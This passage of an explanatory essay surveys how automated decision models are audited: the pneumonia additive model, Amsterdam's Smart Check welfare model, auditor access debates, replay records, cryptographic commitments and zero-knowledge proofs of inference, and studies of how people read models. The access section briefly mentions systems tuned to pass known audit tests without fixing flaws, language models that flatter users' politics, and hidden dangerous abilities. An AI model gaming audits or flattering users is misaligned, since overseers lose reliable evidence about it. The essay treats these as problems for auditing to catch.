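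About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had one term for each feature and ten heatmaps for pairs of features. On patients kept out of the training data, its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the other two.

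The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive treatment was again the cause. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, Caruana writes that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule about it. In hindsight, the decision to reject the networks therefore looks even better justified.

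Another term exposed an oddity in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute, which is surprising for such an important measurement. The dataset had no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently the hospitals had treated all such rates as normal and entered them as 0.

The simplest way to repair the model is to delete the asthma term. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. But the predictions would then not account for asthma, even though patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. Experts could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They would have to use medical judgment to decide by how much, since the data presumably include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment.

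Editing a term is also safer than removing the feature and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining changes the curves for any remaining features that are correlated with the removed one. The asthma pattern could therefore return through a related feature, such as wheezing.

Whether the original model was faulty depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive. It needs repair only before someone uses it to decide on treatment.

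The people who examined the model had also built it, and they had no written standard to check it against, so their examination was not quite an audit. They recognized the problem because they knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. A reader without that knowledge could have understood every curve without noticing the problem.

### Standards that depend on who applies

Medical knowledge was enough to make the asthma term look suspicious. Some faults can't be found by reading the rule alone, because they depend on both the rule and the applicants.

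A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. Suppose again that the law forbids the lender from using birthplace. The loan model does not use it, as anyone can confirm by reading the rule. Suppose also that none of this year's applicants has missed a payment and that half have high debts, whatever their birthplace or time in their job. Of the applicants born in the country, 20% are in a new job, compared with 60% of those born abroad. The lender refuses applicants who have both high debts and a new job, so it refuses 10% of those born in the country and 30% of those born abroad.

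The 20% and 60% are not in the rule, so an auditor could study it forever without discovering the gap. Cen and Alur's formula for one common standard of group fairness makes this explicit:

g(f) = |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 2]| − η

E is the average over the applicants in a group, and η is the largest gap allowed. With f(x) = 1 for a refusal, the loan model has a gap of 0.2, so it fails if η is below 0.2. The averages depend on how common each kind of applicant is, but whether an added risk factor can ever turn a refusal into an approval does not depend on who applies.

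### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran into this problem even with a readable model. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to decide which ones the city should investigate for errors. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies it as an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalized additive model like the one for pneumonia. It had 15 features and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An investigation could involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, so being flagged by mistake was harmful.

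The features included the applicant's assets, any previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. Readability helped at this stage because the city could show its list of variables to the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, which objected to the use of birth year. The developers then removed variables that could discriminate, according to openresearch.amsterdam, but the council still wanted the project stopped.

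The first model turned out to be biased despite these precautions. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
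| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. If the two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on all four measures, so auditors have to choose a measure first. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

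The training data were a possible source of bias. The model had learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its label for cases worth investigating was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. If caseworkers had been harsher on some groups, the curves could have reproduced that bias without looking strange.

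The developers responded by reweighting the data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the other cases. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups.

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones. Since the reweighted model had looked fair by nationality in the earlier tests, the reversal must have come from differences in the applicants, differences in how investigators judged them, or chance, and the city could not have determined which by rereading the model.

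With so few applications, the gap could plausibly be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (both numbers are illustrative), an unbiased model would produce a gap of 22% or more between the sexes about one time in 13. The auditors also compared several groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap would look large.

Accounts of the pilot differ. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city investigated more people and was hardly any better at finding applications with problems. The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. By either account, the city did not get the assurance it wanted about discrimination, and the alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city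 went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

The *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the city's earlier statement that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Someone relying on the register for evidence would find this claim without the results of the pilot.

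Lighthouse Reports, a third-party auditor, had unusually good access, including to the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law kept its journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust these numbers, although they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city also could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of the new figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Although the model was easy to read, the records were not good enough to reproduce the audit exactly.

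### How much access auditors need

Lighthouse Reports needed the outcomes of real cases more than the curves. Researchers disagree about what auditors should generally be able to demand.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. The auditor's choice of queries can bias the results, and a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't examine a system's parts separately, for instance to find out whether a language model refuses a harmful request itself or a filter blocks the answer. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the system fail, which is usually much more efficient than guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to check for hidden dangerous abilities.

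Casper and colleagues give the example of language models that flatter their users' political views. An auditor can question a model and see whether its answers look like flattery. An auditor who can examine the model's internal values can also check whether they contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, that is stronger evidence than the answers alone that the model will not adjust what it says to the user's politics. This evidence is only as good as the method used to detect the information, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

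Cen and Alur instead ask which form of access an auditor needs most. Models that share training data, a training procedure or a network design can still behave very differently, so none of these materials is conclusive evidence about the system people will use, whereas the trained model's answers are. Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and auditors can reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's design. They can also test situations that have not yet arisen. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access.

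The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a minimum level of access need not be sufficient. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues say that even white-box access does not guarantee a rigorous audit. In practice, they disagree about how often auditors need more than queries. Cen and Alur think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny.

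The access an auditor needs depends on the standard. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. These rates are averages, and Cen and Alur reasonably argue that an auditor who knows the mix of applicants can estimate them from queries. But if a standard prohibits an outcome entirely, queries aren't enough, because 3,000 queries without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of 0.1%. The auditor then needs the model's decision rule and a way to reason about it. This is much easier with a white box algorithm than with a large neural network, where an auditor with white-box access may still face a coNP-complete problem.

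The amount of evidence also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that keeps a starting assumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor starts by assuming that the system complies, the developer gains by disclosing as little as possible, because weak evidence leaves the assumption in place. If the auditor starts by assuming that it does not comply, the developer has a reason to disclose more. Local Law 144's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't specify which assumption applies. The choice matters because a test can reject its starting assumption but can't confirm it. If the auditor assumes compliance and the hiring tool is fair, no amount of data will produce a significant result in its favor.

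Even a proof about every possible case applies only to the model the auditor examined. Cen and Alur say that ensuring this evidence reflects the deployed system is still an open problem.

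## Showing that the audited model made the decision

Many places in the United States allow only certified voting software at polling stations. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) reports that polling stations have often run newer, uncertified versions anyway, because of pressure to add features or fix bugs. The certificates were genuine, but they did not cover the software in use.

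An auditor may read a white box loan model and approve it while the lender's computer runs last year's version, or runs the approved version on the wrong inputs. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence of how the model actually ran when it made the decision. Creel calls this kind of knowledge run transparency.

### Replaying one decision

The most direct check is to run the decision again from its record and see whether the result is the same. The record therefore has to include everything that could have changed the result. For one invented applicant to the loan model, it might look like this:

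| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Date of decision | March 10, 2026 |
| Inputs and their sources | Gross pay $48,000 and take-home pay $38,000 a year (payslips); debts $18,000 and no missed payments (credit report); current job began in January 2025 (employer's letter) |
| Preprocessing | "Income" means yearly take-home pay |
| Model version | 2.1 |
| Parameters | 3, 2 and 1 points; cut-offs of 40% and two years |
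| Threshold | Refuse at 3 points or more |
| Random seed | None, because the model uses no random numbers |
| Human override | None |
| Result | 3 points, refuse |

The auditor first calculates that the applicant's debts are 18,000 / 38,000 = 47% of income. This is above 40%, so D = 1. The applicant had been in the job for 14 months, so J = 1, and had missed no payments, so M = 0. The score is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3, so the lender should have refused the loan, as it did.

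Suppose the record leaves out the preprocessing line, and the lender has since redefined income as gross pay. An auditor who uses the current definition gets 18,000 / 48,000 = 37.5%, so D = 0, the score is 1 and the answer is "approve". It looks as if the lender broke its own rule. Even with the correct points and threshold, the auditor cannot tell whether the definition changed, a clerk made a mistake or someone interfered.

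The date can cause the same error. If the auditor replays the case a year later and the software uses the current date, it calculates that the applicant has been in the job for 26 months. J becomes 0, the score falls to 2, and the replay again approves a loan that the lender refused.

The record needs the original figures and their sources as well as the three values M = 0, D = 1 and J = 1. If the lender stored only the three values, the replay would succeed every time, but it would test only the addition. For example, if the lender's policy called for gross pay and a programmer had used take-home pay by mistake, D would be wrong and the replay would still confirm the refusal.

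Overrides need a separate entry in the record because a replay reproduces only the model's output. If the model approved a loan and an employee then refused it, the record should include who refused it and why.

Large models are harder to replay because computers round their arithmetic. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real machines keep more digits, but a neural network adds up so many numbers that the order of addition can still change the result. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a language model's results can change with the software routine that does the arithmetic and with how many requests the machine processes together. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one changed token affects all the later ones. An exact replay therefore requires fixed rounding rules as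 well as the random seed that the model used to choose its words.

### Where the model came from

The record above identifies version 2.1 and its points but does not show how the lender arrived at them, which is the model's provenance. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should save. For the data, this includes the sources, the collection dates, each preprocessing step and who did it, the labels and who assigned them, and the division into training and test cases. For the model, it includes the parameters, the training settings, the source code, and the software and hardware environment. Amsterdam could not recreate one of these items, the original division of its Smart Check data.

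Vonderhaar and colleagues tested the idea on a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They saved the datasets, preprocessing steps and resulting formula, then rebuilt the model in Excel from that record. They removed the empty data points, rescaled the input variable and calculated the line, which matched the original.

They present provenance as a way to verify that a model is interpretable, which goes too far. The line was easy to understand because a line is simple, not because its history was recorded. In another experiment they used a more complex model, and they accept that nobody could simulate its behavior from its record. Provenance makes a model more auditable because other people can check how it was built, but a neural network is still a black box even if its development history is perfectly recorded.

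Both kinds of record also depend on the honesty of whoever keeps them. Kroll and colleagues mention that intruders often rewrite a computer's logs to hide what they did, so organizations send important logs to separate machines with restricted access. This protects the lender from intruders, but the lender could still deceive applicants by fabricating a record after the fact.

### Procedural regularity

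Kroll and colleagues define procedural regularity as decisions made "under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". They break it down into four properties that a computer system can guarantee:

- The decision-maker used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the whole rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
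- No interested party controlled any random inputs.

Replaying the loan decision tests only whether it can be reproduced. A lender that wanted to turn down one applicant could look up her file, choose cut-offs that exclude her, and apply them exactly, and the replay would still succeed. Kroll and colleagues give a similar example with taxes, where giving extra weight to a particular postal code, gender and month of birth could be enough to single out one person for an audit.

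Kroll and colleagues argue that requiring organizations to publish their source code, a common proposal, is often neither sufficient nor necessary. It is insufficient partly because the code for a machine learning system may contain only the learning procedure, while the rule that decides cases comes from the data. Some systems also change so often that the published version is out of date before anyone has analyzed it. Even when the code is complete and current, people can still wonder whether the organization used it in their case.

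Publication can also do harm. If a tax authority publishes the warning signs it looks for, evaders can avoid them, and publishing the inputs would expose people's finances. Kroll and colleagues consider publication unnecessary because cryptography can establish procedural regularity while the rule stays secret. But someone who wants to know why she was refused, or to argue that the rule is unfair, still needs to learn something about the rule.

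### A lottery that nobody can check

The Diversity Visa Lottery shows why publishing code may not resolve doubts about a decision. Each year the US State Department makes up to 50,000 permanent resident visas available to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. It groups applicants by country of birth, puts each group in random order, and selects people from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the government favors certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who believe the visa was a reward for secretly helping the United States. Programming errors also led the department to announce incorrect results for the 2012 lottery.

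According to Kroll and colleagues, the software apparently got its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which supplies different ones each time. If the department published the code and the full list of applicants, anyone who ran the program would get different winners from the official ones. The mismatch would prove nothing, because the code could have produced either set.

An official could exploit this by running the program repeatedly and keeping a result he liked. An applicant with a one-in-100 chance wins about once in every 100 runs, which a computer could finish in minutes. The code could have produced the published winners in a single fair run, so reading it would not reveal the cheating.

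The remedy is to generate all the random numbers from a seed, a short starting value. A fixed formula turns the seed into a long series of numbers that look random but are the same every time. Anyone with the seed, the code and the list of applicants can reproduce the order exactly.

But an official could also try many seeds. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest combining a value that the department fixes in advance with one that it cannot control, such as numbers drawn at a public ceremony. The department must also fix the list of applicants before the draw, because reordering the list would change who wins. Even then, it could add invented applicants and give any visas they won to its friends. Preventing that requires further safeguards, such as those that researchers have developed for secure voting.

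### Fixing a rule without revealing it

The department has to fix its value before the public draw, but if it announced the value, it would no longer be secret. A lender that wants to prove it has not changed a confidential rule has the same problem. The solution is a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope. A simple version works like this:

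1. The lender writes the exact rule in a file and adds a long random number, called the opening key.
2. It runs the file and key through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short string of characters.
3. It publishes the string somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
4. If a court later wants to see the rule, the lender hands over the file and the key. The court runs the same hash function and compares the result with the published string.

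Changing even one character in the file would give a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same one, so the lender cannot swap the rule later. The key also prevents anyone from working backward from the string to the rule. Without it, a competitor who knew the form of the loan model could try every combination of points from 0 to 9 and every threshold from 1 to 27. A computer could hash all 27,000 of these rules in less than a second to see which one matched.

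A commitment does not force the lender to cooperate. The lender could lose the key, refuse to hand it over, or have committed to a meaningless file from the start. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could then assume the missing contents would have counted against the lender, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The larger problem is that the lender could commit to one rule and use another to make its decisions.

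### Proving that the committed rule was used

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the audited model made a decision. It convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues propose that a decision-maker publish three commitments for each decision: A for the rule, B for the person's inputs and C for the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the rule in A to the inputs in B gives the outcome in C. If every proof refers to the same A, the decision-maker applied the same rule to everyone.

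Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the parts from which such proofs are built. For the loan model, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The lender expresses the decision as equations. If the point values are the secret numbers a, b and c, one equation is score = aM + bD + cJ. Others ensure that the outcome is a refusal exactly when the score reaches the threshold.
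2. It commits to all the numbers in the equations, including intermediate results such as the score.
3. Software combines the equations into a claim that two mathematical curves are identical, and the checker compares the curves at a random point.
4. The lender disguises its answers with random numbers in a way that leaves the comparison valid but hides the rule and the applicant's data.

The comparison in step 3 works because different curves meet at few points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks one of a billion points at random, a false claim that the lines are the same has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. The curves in real proofs can cross more often, but the checker also chooses from far more points.

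The same method can prove certain facts about a secret rule. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a person's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. The lender could prove the same for birthplace, which an explanation of one refusal could not rule out as a factor. The proof would not rule out the use of proxies for birthplace.

The auditor also has to know that A contains the rule it examined. If the lender opens the commitment for the auditor, the auditor can simply print the string in its report. This is harder when the auditor may only submit test cases. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that outside evaluators of AI models currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*,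 South, Camuto and colleagues propose attaching zero-knowledge proofs to evaluation results, including fairness checks. If the evaluation and the later decisions refer to the same commitment, they concern the same model.

### What the proofs cost

For the loan model, a proof would cover three multiplications and a comparison, so it should take little computation. Large language models are harder because a proof has to account for every intermediate value, and it uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips are designed for fast, approximate arithmetic. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving how a model was trained therefore still takes a great deal of computation.

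Proving a single answer has become much cheaper. These figures are for three systems, each running on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models:

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 110 | 19 MB |

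The chips and text lengths differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of the progress. A closer comparison is possible for FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time for the same number of tokens. Pogorelec adds that committing to the model takes 39 minutes, but one commitment is enough for about 16 million requests.

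Proving an answer with FlashProve still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it, and proving it with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as much. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which would be a lot for a casual question to a chatbot but very little for a decision about a loan.

A lender could prove only a sample of its decisions. It would publish its commitments as it went along, and an auditor could later pick 300 decisions at random and demand proofs for them. If all 300 proofs are valid, the 3/n limit for random tests gives 95% confidence that the lender used a different rule in at most 1% of cases. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19. An applicant who wanted certainty about her own case could ask for a proof of that decision.

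Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters, so it is suitable only for models that are already public. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version and the original agree on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time, so the lender would have to use the whole-number version for its decisions, and the auditor would have to examine that version.

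FlashProve hides the parameters, but Solberg notes that by default each proof covers only one token. That might be enough for a one-word decision, but not for a written explanation. FlashProve also does not check random word choices, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that the protocol is secure, although Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the Lean version matches the code that runs.

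Checks that need less computation give weaker assurance. Xia and colleagues mention secure chips that certify which software they run, which requires trusting the manufacturer. They also mention having several providers repeat the computation, which works if at least one is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the full trace of a run and then reveals randomly chosen parts. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof using zkLLM. But the method assumes that a different model would produce noticeably different intermediate values, which has been observed but is not mathematically guaranteed.

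### Valid proofs of bad decisions

Kroll and colleagues stress that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. A lender could commit to "refuse anyone who has missed a payment or was born abroad", apply it to every applicant, and attach a valid proof to every refusal. To discover the problem, someone would have to open the commitment and read the rule, or demand a proof that birthplace makes no difference.

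The inputs can also be wrong. If B lists a missed payment that never happened, the proof still correctly shows that the rule leads from that record to a refusal. The applicant can discover the mistake only by seeing what the lender recorded about her.

The proof covers only what the program did. If an employee later reverses the decision, the proof for the original outcome remains valid, so an auditor has to compare C with the letter the applicant received.

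## What people find when they read a model

Cryptography can prove which rule a lender used, but someone still has to read the rule to judge whether it is bad. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with small models and members of the public.

### Four experiments with apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. They preregistered all four, which means that they put their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. The simpler of their two models was

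price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet gets a price of $840,000. The other model kept these three numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models gave the same prediction for every apartment but one.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into five groups:

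| Features in the model | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| two | visible | 248 |
| eight | visible | 247 |
| two | hidden | 247 |
| eight | hidden | 256 |
| no model | – | 252 |

Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment. After ten practice apartments, each participant went through twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

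The researchers chose the last two apartments because the models would misprice them. Both models add $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with two or three bathrooms. The researchers made up the three-bathroom apartment, which both models priced at about $1.5 million.

People who saw the two-feature calculation were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Their average error was nearly 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other groups with a model, which is a large effect. (This and the other effect sizes are calculated from the paper's test statistics.) People who saw the eight-feature calculation were the worst, even compared with those who saw no calculation.

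Understanding the model did not lead people to follow it more. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple calculation departed from the model about as much as those with the hidden eight-feature model did; the difference was 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. People would have made better estimates by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were on these apartments.

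For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's calculation corrected its inflated price less than people who could not. Their estimates were about $37,000 closer to that price, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. This is a small effect on a price of $1.5 million, but it goes against the usual expectation that a visible rule makes errors easier to catch. The result for the apartment with two bathrooms was less clear. People who saw the calculation did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction, but their estimates were less accurate.

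A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them near the US median. The results were similar, but the gap on the three-bathroom apartment was larger, at 0.34 standard deviations.

### Why people missed the mistakes

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about any model. They then saw the predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the calculation were no worse at correcting the model's errors. The researchers also measured how far each person moved toward the model, using the "weight of advice":

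|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

This measure is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. It did not differ significantly between people with the simple visible model and people with the hidden eight-feature one. Labeling the hidden model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for the earlier failures. One was information overload, with so many numbers on the screen that people didn't notice the apartment was odd. The other was anchoring, since people who had just worked out the model's inflated price may have stuck close to it, while those who couldn't see the calculation had guessed that the model's price would be lower than it was, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange number of bathrooms.

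The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, removed the guessing step and with it this anchor. It split participants into four groups of 195 to 202 people, according to whether they saw the calculation and whether they got a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The two unusual apartments each had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the second was only 350 square feet.

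As before, without the warning, people who saw the calculation stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not, by about 0.36 standard deviations on each apartment. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one it fell to 0.16, which is not statistically significant, though the drop from 0.36 could also be chance. The results fit the overload explanation well, since telling people to look at the apartment removed most of the harm, but they do not prove it because the experiment did not record what people looked at.

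This result does not show that readable models make errors harder to find in general. The participants were laypeople on a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 who were asked to estimate a price. They were not asked to look for faults in the model or given a standard to check it against. The researchers did look for faults, and they saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They built the traps around that error, and they remark that finding it would have been harder with a black box. The physicians had a similar experience with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. A readable model seems to help people who study it for errors more than people who use it while deciding something else.

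### What makes a rule hard to read

Developers often judge how hard a model is to read by its size. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested this assumption with rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. People had to work out what the rules recommended, check a recommendation against the rules, or say whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was correct.

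Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each new concept added about six. In the loan model, for example, defining "stretched" as having high debts and a new job would shorten the rule to "refuse if the applicant has missed a payment or is stretched". People in the experiments were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions instead of naming them, although programmers tend to like such definitions.

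None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But the type of question did affect it. People's odds of correctly judging the effect of changing a fact were between a fifth and two-thirds of their odds of correctly working out a recommendation. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change is asking the harder type of question.

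Mathematical formulas show a similar pattern. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 responses to an online quiz about randomly generated formulas. They combined correctness and confidence into a percentage score, and found that this equation predicted it best:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

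Size counts every variable, number and operation. Adding a variable with a plus sign therefore lowers the score by 0.9 points. Adding a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine applies directly to something like a square root. The loan score, 3M + 2D + J, would get about 75. The equation explains only about half of the variation, so it is a rough guide.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger, 2024) found that the number of peaks and dips in an additive model's curve predicted how much mental effort people said the plot required. This agrees with Koike's complaint about jagged curves, although the 57 participants rated their own effort.

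Rules are also harder to use when several apply at once. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines methods that add up the contributions of all the rules that fit a case. Each rule is easy to read, but two rules about the same feature can support opposite conclusions, and then neither alone shows what the model concludes. The paper analyzed fitted models and did not test readers.

### Tables, trees and weights

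The same rule can be easier to use in one format than in another. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had business students classify credit applicants, check statements against a model, and judge whether two models were equivalent. The students, who had never used any of the formats, did best with decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry, like the eight-row table for the loan model. Full tables soon get too long to read, so this advantage presumably holds only for small models.

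In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gathered answers to 98 questions from 69 people, using trees with 3 to 11 endings. People were slowed down most by how far into the tree they had to go for the answer. But when they rated whole trees for comprehensibility, the number of endings predicted the average rating almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Both versions of simulatability that Lipton described therefore appear in human readers, one when they trace a case and the other when they try to take in the whole model.

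*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared small decision trees with lists of weights. Its 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify mushrooms or wines. The trees and weights were surrogates that agreed with the network on 90% of cases, so a participant who applied them perfectly would have scored about 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

With the explanation on screen, people were right about the mushrooms 78.7% of the time using the tree and 65.6% using the weights. When people had to remember the tree, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets. The weights were easier to remember, and people who recalled them were right about the wines 72.3% of the time. Neither format was better overall, which may be why earlier comparisons contradict each other.

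The participants did much worse when they had to change the network's prediction by altering one fact. On the wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. Some of these failures occurred even though participants read the surrogate correctly, because its prediction can change at a different point from the network's.

These scores probably overstate how well the general public would do. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension test, and Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others got practice questions wrong. Some of the people excluded were no doubt rushing to get paid.

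### Right answers and wrong ideas

People can predict a model's outputs well without knowing its rule. In one group studied in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of an AI's 20 outputs. When they were asked to state the rule, 12 got it right, nine gave a wrong one and two reported no pattern. An auditor like those nine could pass a test on sample cases and then misdescribe the model in a report.

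Readers also infer things that a model or its explanation does not state. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people on what explanations conveyed and what they left unspecified, and warn that people over-interpret the unspecified information. In experiments by Kliegr (2017) with nearly 3,000 judgments, people who rated the plausibility of learned rules tended to neglect how many cases supported each rule. There was also some evidence that people misunderstood the word "and", a concern for anyone who publishes a rule list.

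People's trust in an explanation is a poor sign that they understand it. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six ways of displaying explanations of biased models. The display people trusted most had the second-lowest comprehension score (23.9, against 41.2 for LIME), and people also perceived the least bias with it. The explanations were post-hoc, so the result may not apply to a rule that people read directly.

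### Doctors, data scientists and other professionals

Professionals often do better, though the evidence is more limited. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, concluded that doctors can correctly interpret the curves and heatmaps of additive models and feel confident doing so. But the researchers also identified several problems and found that interpretability depended on how complex the curves were.

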